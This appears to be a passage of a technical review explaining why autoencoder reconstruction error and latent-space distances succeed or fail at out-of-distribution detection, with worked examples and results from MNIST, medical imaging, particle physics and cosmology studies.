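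A sigmoid unit behaves differently because its output levels off at 0 for very negative inputs and at 1 for very positive ones. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the output of a sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input grows. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves a similar result along any direction for networks that use tanh, which has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. Even if the last layer is linear, it combines bounded numbers with fixed weights, so all the network's outputs lie in a bounded region. An input 1,000 units outside that region has a reconstruction error of at least 1,000. A sigmoid network therefore cannot reproduce inputs arbitrarily far from its data, though the bounded region may be much larger than the region the ID data occupy.

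The theorems suggest that bounded units, rather than smoothness, protect a sigmoid network far from the data. Bouman and Heskes attribute the difference to smoothness, saying that functions with a kink, like the ReLU, suffer most from this failure and that infinitely smooth ones, like the sigmoid, generally behave better. But the proof in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* depends only on how the activation function behaves for very large positive and negative inputs. Swish is smooth but approaches the ReLU there, so an autoencoder built from it should extrapolate as a ReLU network does.

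Image autoencoders often use ReLUs inside the network and a sigmoid at the output to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. This bound doesn't help much with detection, because the pixels of OOD images lie in the same range.

### Low errors beside and between the training data

Bouman and Heskes looked for these effects in small autoencoders with two inputs and a one-dimensional latent code. They drew 100 points from one bell-shaped cluster, 100 from each of two bell-shaped clusters, or 100 from a noisy parabola, and mapped the reconstruction error over the surrounding plane. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as nearly perfect reconstruction.

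When trained on a single cluster, the ReLU network reconstructed inputs almost perfectly in an area well outside the data, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. Training on the parabola data produced even larger areas of this kind, and a deeper network with up to 100 units per layer had them too. A sigmoid network trained on the single cluster did much better, since its low-error area ended roughly where the data did.

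When the training data formed two clusters, both the ReLU and sigmoid networks failed in the space between them. The ReLU network reconstructed an area in the gap well, which Bouman and Heskes attribute to units that training had probably left close to their initial values. The sigmoid network had a band of low error across the gap, with smaller errors there than on many training points.

An autoencoder can fail by interpolating across a gap in the data or by extrapolating beyond the data's outer edge. These failures have different causes, and bounding the activation function addresses only extrapolation. To see why interpolation is hard to avoid, suppose that the ID data form two separate groups and that the code is a single number. The codes of one group end at 0 and those of the other start at 1, so no ID codes lie between 0 and 1. Let g(z) be the code obtained by decoding z and then encoding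 the result.

A network that separates the groups well might move codes just above 0 down toward 0 and codes just below 1 up toward 1. Then g(z) − z is negative near 0 and positive near 1. Since the encoder and decoder are continuous, this difference must equal zero somewhere in the gap. At that point, encoding the decoder's output returns the same code, so the network reproduces the output exactly. Because this code lies outside S_ID, the output is an OOD input with an error of zero.

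The network can avoid reproducing any output decoded from the gap between the two groups only by moving every code in the gap towards the same group. Leaving the codes where they are would be worse, because the network would then reproduce all of these outputs.

The two failures also differ in how far the code lies from the mean training code. An extrapolated code is far from the mean, while a code halfway between two equally sized groups of training codes may coincide with it.

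### Digits made by the decoder

Bouman and Heskes then used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional autoencoder, which processes images with small sliding filters, on some of the digits. It encoded each image as two latent numbers. They laid a grid over this latent space, decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the whole autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

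A network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 had an area of low error beyond the training codes. Decoding the code (−4.2, −5.2) gave an image that shared features with the training digits but did not resemble any of them. Its error was 0.014, against a minimum of 8.47 on the training images. A network trained on the digits 0 and 1 had a very small area of low error where the two classes met. An image decoded from this area mixed features of a 0 and a 1, and its error was 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61. The 4-5-7 image is an example of extrapolation and the 0-1 image is an example of interpolation.

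The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the errors may be on different scales. The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels with values from 0 to 1, so no error should exceed 1. The best training image's error of 8.47 is therefore probably a sum over the 784 pixels. If the synthesised image's 0.014 is also a sum, its error is about 600 times smaller. If 0.014 is a mean, it corresponds to a sum of about 11, and the synthesised image has the larger error. Bouman and Heskes compare the two figures directly, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale.

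Even on a common scale, synthesised images have an advantage over real ones in the comparison. Two latent numbers cannot encode all the detail in real handwriting, so every training image loses something in reconstruction. A synthesised image contains only what the decoder can produce, so its error will be low whenever the encoder maps it back to roughly the code it came from. This could also happen with a synthesised image of an ordinary 4.

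The experiment is therefore good evidence that the learned range includes images that are not ID and that the network can reproduce them, but it is much weaker evidence about naturally occurring inputs. The reconstruction is always in the learned range, so the error is at least the input's distance from that range. With two latent numbers, the range is a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, and a natural image would have to lie close to this surface to receive a low error. Bouman and Heskes caution that the encoder maps many images to the same code, so the error at a grid point may differ from that of a real image with the same code.

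An attacker with access to the decoder can find such images deliberately by generating candidates and keeping those with low reconstruction errors. Bouman and Heskes recommend that users run the same kind of search before relying on a detector.

A low error far from the training codes can also be harmless. In the network trained on 0s and 1s, one low-error area at the edge of the 1s contained few training codes, but a code from it decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant. This is a legitimate 1, so its code belongs to S_ID. A code's position relative to the training codes is therefore only a guide to whether it meets the latent precondition.

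The low-error areas were also unstable. Whether Bouman and Heskes could easily find one depended on the digits they chose and on the random seed for the network's initial weights. In some runs, an area disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next.

### The union, the join and the meet

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, offer a geometric account of why networks reconstruct combinations of ID inputs. They model ID data as several components, such as the different digits, and represent each one by a flat subspace. For curved data, the subspaces are local approximations that hold near a given point. Three sets built from these subspaces serve as reference points for the learned range:

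- The union contains every point that belongs to at least one component.
- The join is the span of the components, the smallest flat subspace that contains them all. It includes every sum of points from different components.
- The meet is the intersection, the points that all the components share.

Suppose the ID data lie on the x and y axes of three-dimensional space. The union is the two axes, the join is the whole xy-plane and the meet is the origin. The distances of four points from these sets are:

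| Point | Distance from the join | Distance from the union | Distance from the meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), ID | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

The distances never decrease from left to right, because the join contains the union, the union contains the meet, and a point is never further from a set than from one of its subsets.

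If the error equals the distance from the learned range, the best range that reproduces all ID data is the union. A network whose range is the join gives (1,1,0) the same score as an ID input, although it still detects (0,0,1). Yamaç and colleagues call this failure "join blindness". If every OOD input in a test set lies in the join, ID and OOD inputs all score zero and the AUROC is 50%. A range that shrinks towards the meet instead loses ID detail, so ID inputs such as (1,0,0) get large errors.

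A linear autoencoder that reproduces both axes cannot avoid join blindness. If it maps (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) to themselves, it must also map their sum, (1,1,0), to itself because it is linear. For the same reason, it exactly reproduces every point on the line segment between them, including the midpoint (0.5,0.5,0).

A nonlinear network with the same number of latent dimensions can do better. For example, a small ReLU network can set the third coordinate to zero and shrink the other two toward zero by the smaller of their magnitudes. It sends (3,1,0) to (2,0,0) and (1,1,0) to the origin. It leaves points on both axes unchanged, and all its outputs lie on those axes, so its learned range is exactly the union of the two axes. But the linear projection onto the plane also has zero training error, so the reconstruction loss does not favour the smaller range. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a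 training term that pushes reconstructions away from perturbed inputs.

The point (1,1,0) is 1 unit from the nearest axis, but this map sends it to the origin, so its error is 1.41. Yamaç and colleagues equate distance and error only for an ideal projection, which returns the nearest point in its learned range and changes nothing when applied a second time. So if the learned range covers the join, the error on (1,1,0) can be zero but doesn't have to be. For the linear network, though, reproducing the ID data exactly is enough to guarantee zero error there.

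Yamaç and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with two components and two latent dimensions. The linear autoencoder's average error was 0.143 on ID test points and 0.136 on anomalies, and its AUROC was 45.6%, close to the predicted 50%. A ReLU autoencoder reproduced the ID points slightly less accurately, with an average error of 0.244, but its average error on anomalies was 1.624 and its AUROC was 100%.

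They interpret both failures described by Bouman and Heskes as signs that the learned range is too broad. That is a reasonable general description, but the join explains only the interpolation failure. If the ID data on the x axis stop at (1,0,0), the point (100,0,0) still belongs to the union, so even a network with the ideal range would reproduce it exactly, as the linear network in the earlier example reproduces (100,100).

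### How real inputs behave

Natural images rarely fall exactly on the learned range, but they can come close enough for a network to recover much of their content. *The model is the message* (2025) describes a convolutional autoencoder that was trained on images from Mastcam, a camera on a Mars rover, and then given a photograph of sunflowers. The output preserved most of the brightness, contrast and separation between shapes but had the colours of the Martian training images. The shapes came through because the network could build them from patterns it had learned. A single photograph doesn't indicate how often such inputs would pass a detector.

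Tests on real digits provide better evidence. Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the network that Bouman and Heskes had trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, then tested it with the other seven digits as anomalies. Reconstruction error achieved an AUROC of 86.6%, so the detector was still useful on real digits even though some synthesised images had very low errors.

The result depended strongly on which digits were ID. With nine latent dimensions, an ordinary autoencoder's AUROC was 89.3% when the ID digits were 4, 5 and 7, and 91.0% when they were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8. It was only 70.4% when 1, 3 and 7 were OOD and all the other digits were ID.

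Averages also hide large differences between OOD digits. To study them, Yamaç and colleagues used a two-stage network, in which a second autoencoder reconstructs the latent codes of the first. They measured both the error of the final image and the change that the second stage made to the code. Thresholds on the two measures together flagged about 5% of ID images. For a network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, each measure flagged the following shares:

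| Digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by change in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| 4 (ID) | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 (ID) | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 7 (ID) | 2.3% | 3.4% |

Image error detected nearly all the 0s and 2s but missed about nine in ten 1s and 9s. These were ordinary handwritten digits, not inputs designed to fool the network.

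The 1s and 9s were probably missed for different reasons. Both measures missed 87% of the 9s, and Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the 9s being close to the ID digits in pixel distance. An input that close can have a low error even if its code lies inside S_ID, so the 9s need not violate the latent precondition.

The 1s fit the description of join blindness better. The change in the code detected more than half of them, and the second stage often turned them into something like a 7. This suggests that the first autoencoder could represent a 1 as a combination of features from its training digits, with a code that did not belong to any of them. The evidence is indirect, because Yamaç and colleagues infer where the 1s lie from the two measures and do not compare the 1s with the span of the 4s, 5s and 7s. A 1 also has less ink than most digits, so even a poor copy may have a small squared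 error.

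## How does reconstruction capacity distort the score?

A network's capacity is how much detail it can reproduce. Capacity may be too high if the network fails to flag most handwritten 1s, or too low if it flags ordinary ID inputs. It depends on the number of latent dimensions, the widths of the other layers, any penalty on the code and the length of training.

Zhou's decoder precondition sets a minimum capacity but no maximum, because it only requires the decoder to be powerful enough to turn every code in S_ID into an ID input. A network that has learned the identity map, f(x) = x, and uses the input itself as the code meets this precondition, since it returns every ID input unchanged. But no OOD input shares a code with an ID input, so every OOD input fails the latent precondition. The network returns OOD inputs unchanged too, so all errors are zero and the AUROC is 50%.

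Too little capacity breaks the decoder precondition. Suppose the ID data are sharp photographs and the network reproduces their shapes but loses their fine texture. Its output for a sharp photograph is then a blurred picture, which is not an ID image, so sharp photographs get high errors. If the blurred picture is then used as an input, the encoder gives it the same code as the sharp original, because the two differ only in texture that the encoder discards. The decoder returns the blurred picture exactly. This OOD input, whose code lies inside S_ID, therefore has an error of zero, while the ID photograph it came from has a large one. The earlier lower bound on the error, dist(r, X) − η − Lρ, allows this because η, the distance between the decoder's outputs and the ID data, is now as large as the missing texture.

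### The identity shortcut and the dispute over it

The "identical shortcut" is one explanation for why autoencoders can reconstruct OOD inputs accurately. Training rewards a network for making its output match its input, so the network can do well by learning to copy any input, without learning what ID data look like. Bouman and Heskes trace this explanation to You and colleagues (2022), Lu and colleagues (2023) and Bercea and colleagues (2023).

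In their 2024 paper *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng argue that the explanation ignores the size of the latent code. They consider a bottleneck that reduces D features to d latent numbers and then expands them back to D features. If d is less than D/2, they say, the network cannot learn the identity map.

Their proof treats both steps as linear, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Copying every feature vector requires

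W₁W₂ = I,

where I is the D × D identity matrix. This gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights. If d < D/2, there are more equations than unknowns, and they conclude that no solution exists.

This conclusion is correct, but counting equations does not prove it, because a system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution. A simpler argument gives a stronger result. W₁W₂ has rank at most d, while the identity matrix has rank D, so a linear bottleneck cannot copy everything whenever d is less than D, and the value D/2 has no special role. The linear proof does not cover the networks in their experiments, which also had ReLUs in these layers. A standard theorem of topology does cover them, because it shows that no continuous encoder can give every point of a D-dimensional space a different code using fewer than D numbers.

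This rules out a network that copies every possible input, but a detector can fail even if its network copies far fewer. Chest X-rays with and without pneumonia are a tiny fraction of all possible 64 × 64 images, and a network could reproduce both kinds accurately while failing on random pixels. Cai, Chen and Cheng acknowledge that networks below their threshold still reconstruct some abnormal regions, which they attribute to neural networks' ability to generalise. Their reply therefore refutes the literal claim about the identity map, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that a network can reconstruct abnormal inputs well.

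An autoencoder with no bottleneck can learn to copy its input unchanged. In the two-stage network that Yamaç and colleagues trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, the second autoencoder passes the nine-number codes of the first through a wider layer of 60 numbers. With ordinary reconstruction training, the second autoencoder left the AUROC at 89.3%. It changed the median distance between an OOD digit's code and the nearest ID class centre by only 0.4%, although it had never seen codes from OOD digits. Yamaç and colleagues explain that the wider network can learn to copy the codes.

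### How many latent numbers?

Cai, Chen and Cheng go further and describe the ideal amount of compression. Let X_n be a healthy image, X_a the same image with a lesion added, and Z the latent code. Write H for entropy, the amount of information in a variable, and I for mutual information, the amount that two variables share. The ideal autoencoder satisfies

I(X_n; Z) = H(X_n) and I(X_a; Z) = H(X_n).

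The first condition means that the code retains everything about a healthy image. The second is meant to ensure that a diseased image's code contains only the healthy part. Ordinary training encourages only the first, so they recommend reducing the entropy of the latent space until it matches that of the healthy images. The simplest way is to use fewer latent numbers.

Their experiments, now two years old, varied the latent dimension on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain MRI scans. The AUROCs were:

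| Latent numbers | RSNA chest X-rays | VinDr-CXR chest X-rays | Brain Tumor MRI | BraTS2021 MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 72.8% |

Four latent numbers worked best for the X-rays, but the MRI sets needed 16 or 32. Cai, Chen and Cheng attribute the difference to greater variety among healthy MRI images, which include slices taken at different heights through the head. A single latent number was too few for the Brain Tumor set, where the AUROC fell well below chance, meaning that a healthy slice usually had a higher error than a slice with a tumour. On the VinDr-CXR images, even the best setting reached only 61.3%, which suggests that choosing the right dimension cannot make a score useful if it contains little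 information about the disease.

They also report that an autoencoder with the best dimension classified whole images better than three more elaborate designs on all four datasets. That comparison favoured the plain autoencoder, because they picked its dimension from the results and fixed the others' dimensions at 16. One of those designs, a variational autoencoder, was better than the plain autoencoder at locating tumours in the BraTS2021 images, with a pixel-level average precision of 44% against 33%.

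A small code can also mix the lesion with the anatomy. In the two-dimensional example, where the network projects inputs onto the line y = x, take (0.5, 0.5) as the healthy input and add a "lesion" of 0.2 to the first coordinate. The code moves from 0.71 to 0.85, and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.6) instead of (0.5, 0.5). The reconstruction error is 0.14, which understates the lesion's size of 0.2. This happens even though the network has the smallest possible latent dimension, because limiting how much information a code can hold does not determine which information the encoder puts there.

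### Why a narrow bottleneck does not secure the latent precondition

The latent precondition depends on where codes lie, which limiting the latent dimension does not restrict. A dimension limit reduces the number of independent directions in which the decoder's output can vary, but not how far the output can go in each direction. For example, the linear network with one latent number still copies (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes accept that a small latent space can prevent the identity shortcut, but they find that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies accurately "even with sufficiently low-dimensional latent spaces".

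The CMS Collaboration, which runs a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, wanted to find semivisible jets, which are sprays of particles that include invisible dark matter. These jets are hypothetical, so the collaboration simulated them. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, it describes each jet by eight features, such as mass and shape, and trains an autoencoder on jets from top quarks, the closest known equivalent. The AUROC was close to 50% with a bottleneck of six numbers, and bottlenecks of two to five numbers gave consistent results.

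The AUROC changed more during training. It rose at first, then fell towards 50% as the network kept reducing its error on the top-quark jets. The number of latent dimensions stayed the same throughout, so a network can become too good at copying its inputs without any change in its bottleneck.

The eight features contained enough information to separate the jets, since the collaboration's alternative training objective separated them well. This objective trains the network to match its low-error region to the training distribution. It performed equally well even when every hidden layer was wider than the input. In this task, a narrow bottleneck was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for detection.

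### Meet preference

An autoencoder with too little capacity drops some ID detail. Yamaç and colleagues argue that a network tends to keep the directions that all ID components share and drop those that belong to only one. They call this "meet preference", after the meet, the set of points common to all the components.

The cause is averaging. Suppose that the ID data come from M equally common components centred on the same point. All of them vary along a shared direction with variance σ_W². Each also varies along a direction of its own, perpendicular to the others, with variance σ_C². In the pooled data, a component's own direction varies only in a fraction 1/M of the examples, so its variance is σ_C²/M. A linear autoencoder with few latent numbers keeps the directions of largest pooled variance. It therefore keeps the shared direction first if

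σ_W² > σ_C²/M.

With enough components, the network keeps the shared direction even if the specific directions have more variance within every component. Suppose there are three components, each with a variance of 1 along the shared direction and 2 along its own specific direction. Pooled across the components, each specific direction has a variance of only 2/3, so a network with one latent number keeps the shared direction.

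Write an input as (s, a, b, c), where s is the shared coordinate and a, b and c belong to one component each. An ID input has at most one of a, b and c different from zero. The network keeps s and sets the rest to zero:

| Input | Error with one latent number | Error with four latent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0), ID | 2.00 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), OOD | 1.41 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 3, 0), OOD | 4.24 | 0 |

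With one latent number, the ID input scores above one OOD input and below the other. Yamaç and colleagues therefore say that meet preference guarantees a loss of ID detail but does not determine the AUROC, which depends on the OOD inputs. With four latent numbers, the linear network copies every input.

Yamaç and colleagues also trained a linear autoencoder with one latent number on their synthetic data with two components. The average error was 1.386 on ID test points and 1.435 on anomalies, yet the AUROC was only 42.2%. The anomalies' errors were much more spread out, so their average could be slightly higher even though the ID point had the larger error in most pairs of one ID point and one anomaly. This experiment demonstrates lost ID detail, but it cannot test for a preference for shared directions because the two components had no direction in common.

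In the more realistic MNIST comparison, two latent dimensions were evidently too few. Raising the latent dimension of the 4-5-7 network from 2 to 9 increased the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. It also increased the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are OOD with the share of OOD images flagged, from 0.693 to 0.780.

It is less clear that meet preference was the reason. The proof covers only linear networks, and Yamaç and colleagues did not measure which features the two-number network kept. It could have lost detail from all three digits for another reason, such as being unable to represent slant, stroke width and digit identity together. Testing only two settings also cannot show where extra dimensions stop helping.

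### Complexity bias

Simple OOD inputs can be easier to reconstruct than ID inputs. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* calls this "complexity bias" and describes it as a well-known kind of outlier reconstruction. This may partly explain the missed 1s.

In a rough model, an image x is the sum of coarse content l and fine detail h, so x = l + h. If the network reproduces the coarse content and drops the detail, its squared error is about ‖h‖², the amount of detail in the input, so the score measures complexity. A blurred photograph has less detail than a sharp one, so it gets a lower error even if the network was never trained on blurred photographs.

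Yamaç and colleagues observed this in a test published in 2026. They trained several networks on 8,693 clean, high-quality photographs and tested them on video frames with five levels of motion blur. They measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in decibels (dB) that rises by 10 dB when the mean squared error falls to a tenth. A variational autoencoder scored 27.59 dB on clean frames and 37.01 dB on the most blurred ones, so its mean squared error was nearly nine times as high on the clean frames as on these OOD frames. The rough model would give this result if blurring reduced the fine detail to about a third of its original strength.

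The AUROCs for four of the blur levels, each tested on 200 frames, show the reversal growing with the blur:

| Blur level | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72.7% | 35.5% |
| 0.4 | 65.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.6 | 67.3% | 11.1% |
| 0.8 | 77.0% | 5.3% |

The variational autoencoder scored frames as more normal the further they departed from the training data. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on its latent codes, which sacrifices fine detail. That is plausible, but the two networks differed in other ways, including size. The variational autoencoder had about 84 million parameters, a hundred times as many as the plain autoencoder. The larger network's low accuracy on clean photographs shows that size does not guarantee a high capacity for reconstruction.

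The plain autoencoder copied nearly everything, whereas the variational autoencoder lost ID detail. The plain autoencoder scored 63.04 dB on clean frames and 62.72 dB on the most blurred ones. At 63 dB, the typical error is less than a fifth of one grey level on the usual scale of 256, so both copies were almost perfect. Across 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater photographs, the plain autoencoder's average AUROC was 50.4% and the variational autoencoder's was 45.2%, so neither was a useful general detector.

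### Shared low-level features

The plain autoencoder copied blurred frames almost perfectly, but when Yamaç and colleagues added random noise to 24 photographs, its AUROC was 100%. It had therefore not learned an exact identity map, which would have reproduced the noise too.

An explanation that Bouman and Heskes attribute to Havtorn and colleagues (2021) fits this pattern better. In work on variational autoencoders, Havtorn and colleagues proposed that a network can reconstruct OOD data because the low-level features it has learned are highly correlated between ID and OOD data. In photographs, these features would include edges, smooth gradients and common textures. A network that can reproduce them and put them in the right places can copy a photograph of almost any subject. Random noise contains few of these features, so the network reconstructs it less accurately.

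Shared features and complexity bias should affect the AUROC differently. If ID and OOD photographs contain the same local patterns in similar amounts, the network should reconstruct them about equally well and the AUROC should be near 50%. Complexity bias should produce lower error for whichever images contain less detail, which can push the AUROC far below 50% when those are the OOD images. Both effects may have contributed to the plain autoencoder's average AUROC of only 29.5% on underwater photographs, if water removed contrast and detail from scenes whose remaining patterns were familiar. The noise test also covers only one kind of noise, and a network that slightly weakens all fine detail would fail it for that simpler reason. The evidence for shared features is therefore suggestive at best.

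### Two-sided tests

If some OOD inputs have unusually low errors, a detector could flag very low errors as well as very high ones. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a baseline for a cosmology competition. The inputs are simulated maps of matter in the universe, like those astronomers infer from slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. Competitors have to detect maps simulated under different physical assumptions from the training maps, without seeing any examples of them.

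The baseline autoencoder compresses each map of about 250,000 pixels into eight numbers. Dai and colleagues compare its error on a test map with its errors on the training maps, and treat a significantly large or small error as a sign that the map is OOD. A low error is a reasonable warning sign here because eight numbers can't capture the map's fine structure and noise. Most of the error probably comes from this missing detail, so a map with weaker fine structure should have a smaller error.

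The competition's score is the average share of OOD maps detected at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%. The autoencoder scored 0.131, about ten times the 0.013 for random guessing, but it still missed most of the OOD maps. A traditional method based on the power spectrum, which summarises how strongly matter clumps at each scale, scored 0.214. Dai and colleagues give no result for a version that flags only large errors, so the score doesn't show whether the two-sided test helped.

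A simple calculation gives a better idea of its benefits and costs. Suppose that ID and OOD errors both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and let A be the AUROC when high errors count as OOD. The two-sided score is the distance of an error from the ID average. Let X be an OOD error and Y an ID error, both measured from that average. The OOD input gets the higher two-sided score when X − Y and X + Y have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and each is positive with probability A, so

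two-sided AUROC = A² + (1 − A)².

For the variational autoencoder at blur level 0.8, A was 5.3%, and the formula gives a two-sided AUROC of about 90%. At blur level 0.2, where A was 35.5%, it gives only 54%, so the two-sided test helps little when the reversal is weak. The test also lowers the AUROC when the original score works. The same network averaged 79% on rain, and a set of OOD inputs with that AUROC would score about 67% under the two-sided test. Someone who knew which way the errors would shift could do better with a one-sided test in that direction, but this requires information about the OOD inputs.

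The formula assumes equal spreads, and the result can be much worse when the spreads differ. With the reversed decoder, the OOD input (1, 0) had an error equal to the median ID error, so a one-sided test gave an AUROC of 50% for such points. A two-sided test gives 0%, because it treats an error in the exact middle of the ID range as the most normal possible.

Unusually low errors can indicate OOD inputs only if ID errors are well above zero. Two-sided tests therefore suit networks that lose some ID detail, such as the variational autoencoder in the blur test. As a network gets better at copying ID data, its ID errors approach zero, and OOD errors can no longer fall clearly below them.

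## When can a distance or density in latent space be trusted?

A score computed from the latent code detects that (100,100) is out of distribution, which reconstruction error fails to do. But latent scores fail on other inputs, and they depend on properties of the encoder that ordinary training does not enforce.

### Three ways to score a code

The Mahalanobis distance from the mean training code depends on how the latent numbers vary together. Suppose each code has two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The squared distance of a code (a, b) is then

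(a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36.

The code (1,1) follows the correlation and has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. The code (1,−1) is at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3.16 because it goes against the correlation. *MaRS* (2026) applies the same formula to reconstruction residuals.

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a code to the closest or k-th closest training code. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the encoded training region, S_ID. However, *ReMaD* (2026) points out that it requires comparing each new input with individual stored examples, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

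A Gaussian mixture describes the training codes as several bell-shaped clusters. Its density is

p(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where cluster j has weight wⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ. The score is −log p(z), so codes in sparse areas score high.

The three scores can disagree completely. Suppose that codes are single numbers and the training codes are −3.5, −3, −2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3.5:

| New code | Mahalanobis distance from the mean | Distance to the nearest training code | −log density, two clusters |
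|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 27.0 |

Under the Mahalanobis distance, the empty gap at 0 is the most normal point of all, while under the other two scores it is the least normal of the three codes. Measuring from the nearest class mean, as ReMaD describes for classifiers, can avoid this mistake, but it requires class labels, which a plain autoencoder doesn't have.

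### Adding latent distance to reconstruction error

In 2018, Denouden and colleagues tested a combination of the two scores in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They had noticed that an autoencoder trained on handwritten 0s reconstructed some other digits better than about half of the 0s in the test set. They suspected that those other digits had codes far from any training code.

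Each network was trained on one digit, with the other nine as OOD. The score was the sum of the code's Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on ID validation images. Bouman and Heskes describe the distance as part of the training loss, but it was used only in the score, so training did nothing to push OOD codes away from ID ones.

The AUROCs for two of the digits show how the benefit depended on the size of the bottleneck:

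| Latent numbers | ID digit 0: error alone | ID digit 0: combined | ID digit 2: error alone | ID digit 2: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 97.9% | 99.5% | 82.7% | 93.8% |
| 64 | 94.4% | 99.4% | 69.6% | 93.7% |
| 256 | 95.4% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| 798 | 90.5% | 80.2% | 65.2% | 59.9% |

With 64 latent numbers, the score combining latent distance and reconstruction error stayed accurate where reconstruction error alone had become much less accurate. With 798, adding the latent distance made detection worse. This may be because a covariance matrix for 798 numbers has about 319,000 distinct entries, while each network had only about 5,000 training images.

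Denouden and colleagues also compared the scores for all ten digits at the bottleneck sizes where reconstruction error worked best. The combined score lowered the average FPR95 from 42% to 31%. It helped for eight digits, made little difference for the 1s and was much worse for the 5s, where the FPR95 rose from 27% to 66%. These are old results on simple images, but they show that adding a latent distance can make a detector better or worse.

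### The encoder must not merge OOD inputs with ID ones

A latent score depends only on the code, so it gives the same value to an OOD input and an ID input that have exactly the same code. For example, no latent distance or density can distinguish (1,0) from (0.5,0.5), because they share a code.

This failure can affect a whole test set. Suppose each OOD input is an ID point moved 0.5 units at right angles to the line y = x. The OOD codes then have the same distribution as the ID codes, so every latent score has an AUROC of 50%. More training codes or a better density model would not help. Reconstruction error still separates the two groups perfectly, because it compares the output with the original input, which contains the information the encoder discarded.

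The data processing inequality states the general rule. If Y records whether an input x is ID or OOD, then

I(Y; E(x)) ≤ I(Y; x).

The code cannot contain more information about Y than the input does, and no calculation on the code can restore what the encoder removed.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) says one reason feature distances and densities fail is "feature collapse", in which a network maps OOD inputs to regions that ID inputs occupy. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) notes that test accuracy alone cannot expose this collapse, because the classifiers it compares on a toy dataset performed equally well.

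Training an encoder to support reconstruction does not always prevent collapse, because the code only needs enough information to rebuild ID inputs. An autoencoder trained on grey digits can ignore colour without increasing its training loss, and so give a red 4 the same code as a grey one. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) added a reconstruction term to the loss of several classifiers and found that some features the classifiers did not need still collapsed completely.

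### The score must fit the encoded training region

Even if the encoder keeps OOD codes separate, a distance or density can detect them only if it describes S_ID accurately enough. The gap at 0 in the earlier table is an example where this description fails, and a mixture fixes it by modelling the two clusters separately.

Bouman and Heskes object that this repair has limits, because anomalies can also lie where ID classes border each other in latent space. In their network trained on 0s and 1s, a code from such a border region decoded to a blend of the two digits. A mixture-model or nearest-neighbour score can flag this code only if a sparsely populated gap separates the two classes. Bouman and Heskes base their objection on maps of reconstruction error and did not test a latent distance or density, so they show that the problem is possible but not how often it occurs.

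A score from a single Gaussian can mislead even when the Gaussian fits the ID codes. If each code consists of 100 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every ID code is about 10 units from the mean. A code exactly at the mean gets the least anomalous score possible, although almost no ID input has a code near it.

Training a variational autoencoder pulls its codes towards a standard Gaussian, which can then serve as a reference distribution. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses this Gaussian to monitor a particle beam with three latent numbers, and reports that the distance from it grew as the magnets drifted. But the score uses only the mean of each input's code distribution, and these means usually vary less than the full distribution. If the means have a standard deviation of 0.8 in one latent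 number and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second, but both give the same distance under the standard Gaussian. Estimating the covariance from the training codes avoids this problem.

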